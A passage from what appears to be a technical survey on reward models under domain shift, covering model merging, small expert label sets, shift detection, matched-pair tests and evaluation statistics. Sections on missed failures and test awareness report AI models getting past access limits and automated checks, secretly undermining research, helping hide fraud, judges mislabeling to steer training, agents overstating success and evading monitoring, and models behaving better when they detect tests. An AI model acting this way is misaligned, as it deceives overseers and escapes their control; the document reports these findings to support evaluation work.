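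The order of training made a large difference. Llama won 56.4 percent of comparisons on news when it was trained to imitate news summaries first and Reddit summaries second, but only 35.2 percent when the order was reversed. In the earlier experiments on planning problems, however, ending on the real task worked better, so a developer should probably test both orders.

Lin and colleagues avoided further training altogether in DogeRM, their 2024 method for merging a reward model with a language model trained on domain text. Both models started from the same pretrained model, so each parameter in one has a counterpart in the other. The merged reward model takes a weighted average of the two:

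merged value = m × domain model's value + (1 − m) × reward model's value

The researchers set m to 0.35. If a parameter is 0.40 in the mathematics model and 0.20 in the reward model, it becomes 0.27 in the merged model. The final layer, which produces the score, comes unchanged from the reward model.

The merged model judged mathematics comparisons more accurately and also got better at picking the right solution to a grade-school problem from 16 attempts, improving from 35.3 to 40.5 percent correct. The method also worked on a different base model, raising accuracy on mathematics comparisons from 55 to 85 percent. For the original model, accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 47.6 to 44.7 percent.

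Merging still requires a few target labels, because the developer has to choose m and too large a value damages the scores. In this case, a few labels were more useful for choosing m than for training. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the reward model on a small labeled set raised its accuracy on the main mathematics test by only half a point, compared with 17 points from merging.

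A successor, *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025), merges a text reward model into a model that processes images, so the merged model can judge answers about images. It compares several merging formulas and uses 400 examples to choose the settings. In medicine, merging should help most where a reward model lacks medical knowledge, but it can't add clinicians' preferences that the medical model never learned.

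### Training on a small set of expert labels

In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) trained a judge on 3,000 medical preference pairs from iCliniq, an online consultation service. To get more out of each label, they had a language model write several judgments of every pair, with reasons, without telling it which answer was preferred. They counted a judgment as correct if it matched the label, then paired every correct judgment with every incorrect one. For example, two correct and three incorrect judgments would turn one label into six training pairs.

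GFRIEND also estimates how confident each judgment is from its perplexity and gives it a level: 2 for confident and correct, 1 for hesitant and correct, −1 for hesitant and wrong, and −2 for confident and wrong. In training, each pair of judgments gets the weight:

weight = log(1 + e^(α × difference in level))

With α set to 1, a pair that contrasts a confident correct judgment with a confident wrong one has a weight of 4.02, compared with 2.13 for a pair of hesitant judgments, so the judge learns most from the mistakes the model was confident about.

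GFRIEND picked the preferred answer in 83.0 percent of 500 held-out medical pairs, compared with 68.0 percent for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same number of labels and 81.0 percent for GPT-4o. With that many pairs, sampling noise could explain the two-point lead over GPT-4o but not the 15-point lead over the standard reward model.

The ablation results are strange, though, because the sampled judgments and the confidence weighting added 15 points together but neither helped alone. Leaving out either one reduced accuracy to between 66 and 68 percent, slightly below the standard reward model. This result needs replication. The pairs also came mainly from one specialty or disease area, and the generated judgments add no new clinical opinions, so the judge may do worse in other areas of medicine.

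Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a linear probe on only 500 labels to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. The probe is a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations. They then used it to label 50,000 more response pairs and trained the policy on those. This is a form of pseudo-labeling in which the standard for judging responses comes from the target population rather than from a teacher.

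For four of the five models tested, training with the probe beat training directly on the same 500 labels. With Qwen 3 14B, an LLM judge preferred the probe-trained model in 47.0 percent of comparisons and the directly trained one in 28.6 percent. The probe was right on about 57 to 62 percent of pairs in this general chat dataset, where human annotators agree with one another on only about 63 percent.

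Galatolo and Beloucif's results also suggest caution in using ordinary aligned models as teachers. In PRISM, a set of preferences from people with diverse cultural backgrounds, preferred and rejected responses formed distinct groups in a pretrained model's activations, but this difference shrank or disappeared after standard alignment training. The experiments didn't include clinicians, but if their preferences are also unlike those of chat users, a probe on a pretrained model might detect a standard that an aligned teacher misses.

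A small target set can also show which source labels to use. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start by giving every source example a weight of 1. They train a reward model and calculate how its loss on the target set would change if each source example counted slightly more. They then lower the weights of examples that increase the loss, raise the weights of those that reduce it, and repeat. Importance weighting corrects only for how common each kind of case is, but these weights can also discount source labels that conflict with the experts' standard. They can't make up for kinds of cases missing from the source data.

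The source data consisted of 155,577 preference pairs from Arena, where users compare chatbots. A small reward model trained on all of them had a loss of 0.663 on comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. Always predicting 50 percent gives 0.693, so by this measure training on the full proxy set helped little. Weighting the source data, with weights learned from 6,796 target pairs, reduced the loss to 0.557. Weights learned on the small model also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters.

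Driss and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed number of target labels. Using 250 to learn the weights and adding the rest to the training data worked best at every total they tried, from about 1,700 labels to 6,796. It did better than using all of them for either purpose alone. Learning weights also helped when the researchers added 110,000 cheap labels from Gemini to 45,000 human ones. The mixture improved on the human labels alone only after they learned weights for it.

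### How many labels, and which cases first

Galatolo and Beloucif come closest to measuring the value of proxy labels. They kept the probe's budget at 500 true labels and increased the number used for direct training. Direct training overtook the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 true labels for most models, and by 1,000 for one. They used DPO, which is sensitive to wrong labels, so with other methods the probe might stay ahead at higher label counts.

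By that measure, the 50,000 probe labels saved the developer about 2,000 true labels at most. At the roughly $2 per example that ClinAlign paid, 2,000 medical labels would cost a little over $4,000, so buying them may be better than relying on a probe. AgentHorizon's annotators spent about three hours reviewing each agent run, so labeling 2,000 runs would take more than 6,000 hours. Methods that save labels are therefore likely to matter more for agents than for ordinary medical questions.

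Unlabeled comparisons can also help when labels are limited. *GRAM* (2025) trained reward models on 100,000 unlabeled response pairs before fine-tuning them on 5,000 labeled pairs of summaries, and the models did better when the unlabeled pairs were also summaries. General data can help too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) added unlabeled general comparisons to 31,000 labeled role-playing examples and raised its best method's score from 65.4 to 70.2 percent. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Its version based on agreement among annotators matched standard training with about 30 percent fewer pairs, but asking annotators to state how strong their preference was gave no significant gain.

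Active learning methods choose which cases to label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, recommends choosing both the comparison and the annotator according to how much the label would improve the reward model. If the model already gives answer A a 95 percent chance of being better, a label confirming this changes the model little, while a label on a pair at 52 percent usually changes it more. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) distinguishes finding the best response from finding the most informative pair. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), Zhao and Jun argue that selection rules borrowed from classical experimental design suit preference data poorly, and their own algorithms needed fewer labels.

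These methods depend on the model's own uncertainty, which is risky when the domain changes. A reward model can be 95 percent sure that a reassuring answer about chest pain is better and still be wrong, and a method that selects only uncertain pairs for labeling would never send that case to a cardiologist. A developer should reserve some labels for randomly chosen target cases and some for cases where a mistake would be dangerous. *ActiveUltraFeedback* leaves datasets for expert domains to future work, so there is little direct evidence on how to divide the labels.

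A small set of wrong labels can also do a lot of damage. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a Llama reward model on 1,000 medical pairs whose labels favored the harmful answer. The model then preferred the harmful answer in 97 percent of legal pairs and 83 percent of financial ones. Real experts would not get every label wrong, but when training depends on so few labels, it is worth paying for a second opinion on them.

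## Finding signs of shift without expert labels

Before paying for expert labels, a developer can look for signs that a reward model is being used beyond what it learned. Several tests need only source data, unlabeled target cases and the model's outputs. These tests can show that target cases look unfamiliar, but they can't show whether experts would judge familiar-looking cases differently.

### Telling the two domains apart

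The most direct test is to train a classifier to guess which domain a case came from. A developer might train it on 5,000 chat questions and 5,000 patient messages, then test it on new ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a random patient message a higher "hospital" score than a random chat question. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the domains apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

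The classifier also helps to find coverage gaps. If it trained on equal numbers of cases from each domain and its probabilities are accurate, they give the importance weight of any case:

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

Here c(x) is the probability that case x came from the target. A message with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 9, so messages like it are nine times as common in the hospital as in chat. Reading the messages with the largest weights shows what the source data lacks.

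A high AUROC doesn't mean the difference matters. A classifier could almost certainly separate Reddit posts from CNN articles, yet OpenAI's 2020 summarization model worked well on both. The classifier may also rely on an accidental detail. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. All six models in one comparison rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those written by the others. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, although all of these transcripts came from real use. The effect remained after the team had another model rewrite up to nine of the final messages. A hospital classifier could similarly get a high AUROC by recognizing the hospital's email signature.

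### Distance from the training data

Distance tests compare a reward model's internal representation of a response with the average for the training data. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for how much the training data varies in each direction:

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the response's representation, μ is the training average and Σ is the covariance, which measures the spread. When h is a single number, D is how many standard deviations h is from the average. If the training average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a response at 16 has a distance of 3.

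*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses this distance to flag responses that exploit the reward model. It compares responses on 15 datasets from before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 labels which responses count as reward hacking, so the comparison depends on those labels being right.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that these distances measure familiarity, not confidence in the answer. A correct answer about a rare metabolic disorder may be far from the training data, while a familiar-sounding answer with the wrong drug dose may be close to it. One variant also measures the distance to a broad, general collection of text and subtracts it, so text that would be unusual anywhere gets a lower score.

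### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models with different random seeds or different parts of the data, then compare their scores. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) defines disagreement as:

U(x, y) = standard deviation of r₁(x, y), …, r_K(x, y)

Here y is a response to prompt x, and r₁ to r_K are the scores from K reward models. Scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 have a standard deviation of 0.1, while scores of −1, 2 and 5 have the same average but a standard deviation of 3. Only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so comparing the models' score differences between two responses is safer than comparing their raw scores.

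*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same labels and found that they still disagreed on pairs from RewardBench's chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning sections. But all ten used the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and each had only 2,048 trainable parameters. If the Gemma model failed to represent a warning sign in a patient's message, none of the ten layers could use it. A single reward model can also estimate its uncertainty by predicting a range of scores. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that this identifies out-of-distribution examples much better than earlier methods.

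Distance and disagreement can also give conflicting signs of shift. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained policies with penalties of different strengths for moving away from their starting point. As the penalty increased, the policies' responses got closer to the reward model's training data, but the reward models disagreed more. The rank correlation with penalty strength was −1.00 for distance and +1.00 for disagreement, though rank correlations don't show how large the changes were. The paper suggests that the responses had become less varied and clustered where the reward models disagreed. A developer who measured only distance would have concluded that a stronger penalty was safer.

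### Falling or unstable confidence

A reward model's confidence on a pair of answers is the probability it assigns to the answer it ranks higher. If average confidence falls from 88 percent on source pairs to 65 percent on target pairs, the model gives the two answers similar scores much more often on the target pairs.

This simple measure may be more useful than an ensemble. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) simulated ensembles of classifiers for deepfake detection, with reviewers who could check only a fixed number of cases. Choosing cases by disagreement alone caught fewer errors than choosing them by entropy, which rises as the average prediction gets closer to 50 percent. The simulations didn't include reward models, but they are a good reason to check what disagreement adds before paying to train ten.

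A developer can also make a small change that shouldn't affect the judgment and see whether the preference flips. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) did this with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model by attaching notes to the answers, such as a tag warning that the better answer contained fabrications. It then tested detectors for unreliable preferences on kinds of notes they had not been trained on. Detectors that used the reward model's raw activations did little better than chance, so a test for distribution shift can itself fail when the shift is new. Detectors that used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more specific features, did much better.

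*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking, during training, the spread of scores, the rate of rejections and disagreement among graders. It also recommends looking for responses that score unusually high but have little support from independent checks. This last signal is especially valuable because the checks provide information that the reward model doesn't.

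### When every model has the same wrong standard

Suppose a hospital receives exactly the same questions about babies' fevers as a general chatbot. A developer's five reward models, all trained on chat users' labels, confidently prefer the reassuring answer. Their agreement, the domain classifier's AUROC of 0.5 and the ordinary distances give no sign of a shift, but pediatricians would choose the answer that asks the baby's age.

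As in the two-worlds argument, none of these tests can detect the problem, because none of them uses a pediatrician's judgment. Adding reward models doesn't help either. We can write the score from model k as:

r_k = r* + b + e_k

Here r* is the score that clinicians' preferences imply, b is the error that every model learned from the chat labels, and e_k is the error specific to model k. Because b is the same for every model, it doesn't affect the standard deviation. If b is 3 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the models' scores also have a standard deviation of 0.1, but their average is wrong by about 3. Using different base models makes the individual errors less alike, but every model still learns from the chat users' choices.

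*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) shows a similar effect in world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. A change in lighting caused the most disagreement within an ensemble, and unusual sequences of actions caused a little. But when the same action began to move a block differently, disagreement didn't reveal the change. The models saw almost the same situations as before, and their predictions didn't use the block's actual response. The paper notes that standard tests of uncertainty change only the inputs, so they would miss this weakness. The experiment didn't involve preferences, but a changed rule of motion closely parallels a labeling-rule shift.

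### Matched-pair tests

A matched-pair test holds the medical or moral facts fixed and changes one thing that shouldn't affect the judgment. Consider a 78-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and whose daughter wants him to start ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the model shouldn't start the ibuprofen without a clinician's approval. The developer can vary the case like this:

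| Version | What changes | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing: the daughter writes to a general chatbot | – |
| Format | The same facts appear as entries in a medical record | No |
| Domain | The chatbot's instructions place it in a hospital | No |
| Tools | The model has a tool that can order the drug | No |
| Control | The man doesn't take warfarin and has no other reason to avoid ibuprofen | Yes |

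The control version is necessary because a model that always refuses would pass all the others.

Suppose the developer writes 200 such cases and compares the original version with the tools version. The model makes the same decision in 150 cases and different decisions in 50. Since the right decision is the same in both versions, at least one of the two must be wrong in each of the 50:

lowest possible error rate = 50 / 400 = 12.5 percent

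The developer gets this figure without an expert grading any of the 400 responses. An expert must still confirm that the facts settle each case, but only once per case, however many models and versions the developer tests. The real error rate could be much higher, because the model may have been wrong both times in some of the other 150 cases. Some decisions also change by chance, so the developer should run the original version twice to see how often that happens.

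Yu and colleagues published an example of the tools version, a simulated bank with 1,500 scenarios. The paired requests from Gupta and colleagues are a looser example, because the requests also differed in wording.

Matched pairs can expose problems in LLM judges too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers varied only one sentence, which told the judge how its label would be used. When told that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of calls. When told that a "yes" would be used as the bad example instead, it gave the wrong label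 in 16.7 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4 and 3.3 percent.

In the first condition, GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1 percent of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1 percent. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so this doesn't show that other companies' judges are more reliable in general. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7 percent, but the model gave no valid label in 75.6 percent of calls, mostly because it refused. Keeping the original definition but leaving out the sentence about consequences reduced wrong labels only to 27.8 percent. A developer who uses a model to produce pseudo-labels should therefore test whether the labels change with their apparent purpose.

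### What standard tests missed

A matched pair tests only a change that the developer thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it got past a limit on outside access and published results that it should have shared only inside the company. In another, it avoided an automated check by taking a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

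OpenAI noticed these failures because it had limited the model to internal use and was monitoring it. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks.

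The report gives no failure rates, and the replays couldn't reproduce each situation exactly. Tests built from known incidents also risk training on near-copies, although OpenAI says improvement on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. The case is strong evidence of a coverage gap, since tests designed for shorter runs gave the model few chances to show this persistence.

Anthropic had already reported large improvements on its blackmail tests, so Lynch and colleagues wrote new simulated workplaces, had an automated auditor run models in them, and read the transcripts for failures. They found models secretly undermining research they objected to, helping a user conceal fraud, mislabeling other models' behavior, and coaching an employee to disclose confidential information. In the research case, the model reported success and admitted the change only when a simulated colleague asked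 direct questions. The team first noticed the mislabeling while reviewing an LLM judge's verdicts. The coaching was visible only across a long conversation, because many individual messages seemed reasonable.

The team then ran each scenario 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the research in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and ten other models never did. In the fraud scenario, models tampered with records in 0 to 20 runs, depending on the model. These figures don't estimate how often the failures happen in real use, because the team was searching for failures and had adjusted the scenarios to particular models. Zero failures in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 percent.

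Records of real use are better for estimating how often a problem occurs. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overstatement of success and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 percent each. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert.

### Models that recognize tests

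Simulated workplaces are less informative if a model can detect that they aren't real. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best in its family. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can identify tests when asked may not do so unprompted. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within months.

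A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

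Some evidence suggests that test awareness makes models look safer. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment in which suppressing features for fake or suspicious content also increased misbehavior.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a matched-pair test by adding one line to a honeypot, which said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. This was a quick test of one environment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

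Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its correct purpose raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered them. This fits peralice's result, because the added line described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark. Awareness can also make capability scores unreliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-research test and decrypted its answers.

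A simple example shows how misleading a good result could be. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10 percent of the tests it takes to be real:

measured misbehavior = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 percent = 2 percent

If the model believes all of its real work is real, it will misbehave there 10 percent of the time. Running more tests would make the 2 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10. A developer also can't compensate by raising every measured rate, because Hsu and Arnesen found an error in the opposite direction. OpenAI similarly cautioned in its report on GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

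One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes recent ones, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them from a fixed opening. This gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested and covers situations that no test writer thought of. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations because they are private. The method also needs an existing service, so a hospital that hasn't yet opened its advice line has no conversations to replay.

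## Estimating the remaining gap with a few expert labels

A few hundred expert labels can show how much worse a reward model will do in a hospital than in general chat, while warning signs can only make a developer suspect that it will do worse. The developer draws cases at random from the target domain, has experts judge them, and keeps them out of training.

### How precise 300 labels are

Suppose clinicians label 300 pairs of answers, and the reward model picks the same answer as they do in 240, or 80 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

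margin = 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 300) = 0.045

Agreement across all the hospital's cases is therefore probably between 75.5 and 84.5 percent. If the reward model scored 87 percent on thousands of source pairs, the generalization gap is about 7 points, but could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 11.5. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many labels.

This formula works poorly on very small samples. If the reward model were right on 28 of 30 pairs, the formula would give an interval of 84 to 102 percent, even though accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 79 to 98 percent. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual error bars tend to be much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

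The formula also assumes that the cases are unrelated. Suppose the 300 pairs come from 60 patients, five from each, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the margin grows from 4.5 to 7.8 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites work in which accounting for repeated samples of the same item could more than triple the standard error.

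A sample also gives a less reliable estimate of accuracy once the developer has used it to make choices. Suppose 20 versions of a reward model all have a true accuracy of 80 percent. If their errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would get about 84 percent on 300 cases by luck. The final estimate should come from cases that weren't used to choose the version.

### When experts find no dangerous errors

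Preference labels don't show how often an answer is dangerous, so the developer also needs experts to check individual answers. Suppose clinicians read 300 of the policy's answers and find no dangerous errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still produce one 5 percent of the time is:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

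The true rate could therefore still be about 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 dangerous answers in 100,000 conversations. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of answers reviewed. To support a rate below 0.1 percent, clinicians would have to review about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous errors. Reviewing that many agent runs at three hours each would take about 9,000 hours.

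Drug safety specialists use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it applies to subgroups too. If only 30 of the 300 cases are emergencies, finding no dangerous errors among them still allows for an error rate as high as about 10 percent. The limit also holds only if the clinicians notice every dangerous error. If they notice only 80 percent of them, the limit for all 300 cases rises from 1 to 1.25 percent.

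Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that 520 clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of nearly 14 toward a harm rate of 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent, but by a factor of only 1.3 toward 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

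More skilled testing can help when adding more prompts can't. Kaur describes an attack that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of 9, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1 percent case. These success rates are invented, and a real developer would need models already known to be safe or unsafe to measure them.

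Even a low failure rate can also add up when an agent runs many times unsupervised. If each run has a 0.1 percent chance of a destructive action, the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent runs is 63 percent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that a clean record puts an upper limit on the risk of a whole campaign only if the developer has a model of how much harm failures cause.

### Finding a failing subgroup

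The 80 percent agreement could hide poor accuracy on emergencies. Suppose 270 of the 300 pairs are routine and 30 are emergencies, and the reward model is right on 227 of the routine pairs (84 percent) but only 13 of the emergencies (43 percent). The average is still 80 percent because emergencies make up only a tenth of the sample. Differences this large are realistic, since the share of dangerous answers in the MOOVE data ranged from 0 to 90 percent across specialties.

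In *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee* (2026), one version of a model that graded the severity of road crashes scored 79.1 percent overall on records it had not seen, but the many crashes with no apparent injury strongly influenced that figure. The test included only 22 fatal crashes, too few for a stable estimate of how well the model recognized them.

Thirty emergencies are also too few to tell whether the reward model is much worse than chance or somewhat better, because the Wilson interval for 13 out of 30 runs from 27 to 61 percent. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the target cases into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The developer can then label more emergencies than a simple random sample would include.

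Suppose the hospital has 9,000 routine pairs and 1,000 emergencies, and clinicians label 150 of each. To estimate the overall average without bias, each labeled pair gets a weight:

weight = pairs in the stratum / labeled pairs in the stratum

| Stratum | All pairs | Labeled | Reward model right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 150 | 126 (84%) | 60 |
| Emergency | 1,000 | 150 | 66 (44%) | 6.67 |

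The raw average of the 300 labels is 64 percent, which is misleading because half of the sample is emergencies. The weighted average is (60 × 126 + 6.67 × 66) / 10,000, or 80 percent. The margin for emergencies is now about 8 points, roughly half of what it was with 30 cases. The overall margin rises from 4.5 to 5.3 points, a small loss of precision that is worth accepting for a usable estimate where mistakes are most dangerous.

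Stratifying helps even more when severe cases are rarer. If they make up 1 percent of messages, a random sample of 300 will contain none about 5 percent of the time. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) proves that, for selecting training examples, uniform sampling is worse than proportional stratified sampling when the groups differ enough, partly because the number of rare cases in a uniform sample varies by chance. In a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), drawing 60 examples from each of ten strata cut the variance of recall (the share of relevant text that a classifier finds) to almost a third of its value under random sampling.

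The developer has to assign cases to strata before experts see them, perhaps with keywords or an LLM judge. Some emergencies will end up in the routine stratum by mistake. The weighted estimate remains unbiased, but each labeled error in that stratum represents 60 cases, so one unlucky draw can noticeably change the estimate. If the developer left out a stratum because it looked safe, the audit would miss any errors there.

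### Prediction-powered inference

An LLM judge can assess all 10,000 pairs cheaply, but its verdicts may be systematically wrong. Clinicians' labels are more trustworthy, but there are few of them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines the judge's verdicts with the clinicians' labels.

Let Y be 1 if the clinician agrees with the reward model's choice and 0 if not. Let f be the LLM judge's verdict on the same question. However bad the judge is, this is true by definition:

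average of Y = average of f − average of (f − Y)

The first term on the right needs no clinicians, so the developer can estimate it from a large number N of unlabeled pairs. The second is the judge's average error, which the n labeled pairs reveal:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

The two sums use different randomly drawn pairs, so their variances add:

variance = Var(f) / N + Var(f − Y) / n

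When N is large, the first part nearly disappears, and the precision depends on how much the judge's errors vary. If the judge is always too generous by the same amount, the correction removes that error completely.

Suppose the 300 randomly chosen labeled pairs from the first example come out like this:

| | Judge says right | Judge says wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician says right | 231 | 9 | 240 |
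| Clinician says wrong | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 255 | 45 | 300 |

The judge says that the reward model is right in 85 percent of these pairs, compared with the clinicians' 80 percent, so its average error is 5 points. On another 10,000 unlabeled pairs, the judge says "right" 86 percent of the time. Then:

estimate = 0.86 − 0.05 = 0.81

variance = 0.1204 / 10,000 + 0.1075 / 300 = 0.00037

margin = 1.96 × √0.00037 = 0.038

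The margin falls from 4.5 to 3.8 points, about what it would be if the clinicians had labeled 430 pairs. Using the judge alone would give 86 percent with a margin of only 0.7 points, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's verdicts by a factor λ in both sums, so a weak judge has less influence. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best value:

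λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

In the example, λ is 0.69, the estimate becomes 80.7 percent, and the margin falls to 3.5 points, about the same as 490 expert labels would give on their own. More judge verdicts would add little, because they can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between Y and f. Here ρ² is 0.40, so 300 expert labels can give at most the precision of about 500.

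### When a judge saves no labels

Suppose another judge labels a random 95 percent of cases "right," regardless of what the clinicians think. It still agrees with them 77 percent of the time, because the reward model is usually right. Without λ, using this judge increases the margin from 4.5 to 5.2 points. The best λ is zero, which returns the margin to 4.5 points, so the judge saves no labels.

Agreement alone is weak evidence that a judge is useful. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have a very high agreement rate while its scores have zero correlation with the true scores. They also prove that if the judge's agreement with the true scores is no higher than the evaluated model's own score, no unbiased method can more than double the value of the expert labels. In their experiments, the value more than doubled mainly when strong models judged much weaker ones. Those models are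 now old, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions. A developer testing a frontier model may have no stronger judge. Larger gains are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

Prediction-powered inference also helps little with errors the experts never found. If the 300 labeled answers contain no dangerous errors, they provide no evidence about how often the judge misses one.

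### Recent uses in model evaluation

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied the method to six datasets from an annual machine translation competition, estimating differences between translation systems from human and automatic scores for the same sentences. With plenty of unlabeled sentences, the share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. The correction also works with a negative correlation, so a metric that consistently ranks sentences in the wrong order can still save labels.

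*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worthwhile if its squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example is right at the upper threshold. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels. One of its demonstrations compares three models on 80 items, of which people labeled 25. In another, a judge in "substantial agreement" with people produces a highly significant difference that isn't real, so Arawjo advises against running tests on uncorrected judge scores.

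*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next. The ordinary formulas assume the choice of cases doesn't depend on earlier labels, so a developer who uses active learning for an audit needs such an extension.

The labeled and unlabeled cases must also come from the same population. A developer can't correct a judge's hospital verdicts with labels from general chat. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose an older correction that can tolerate some differences:

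estimate = (judge's share of "right" verdicts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

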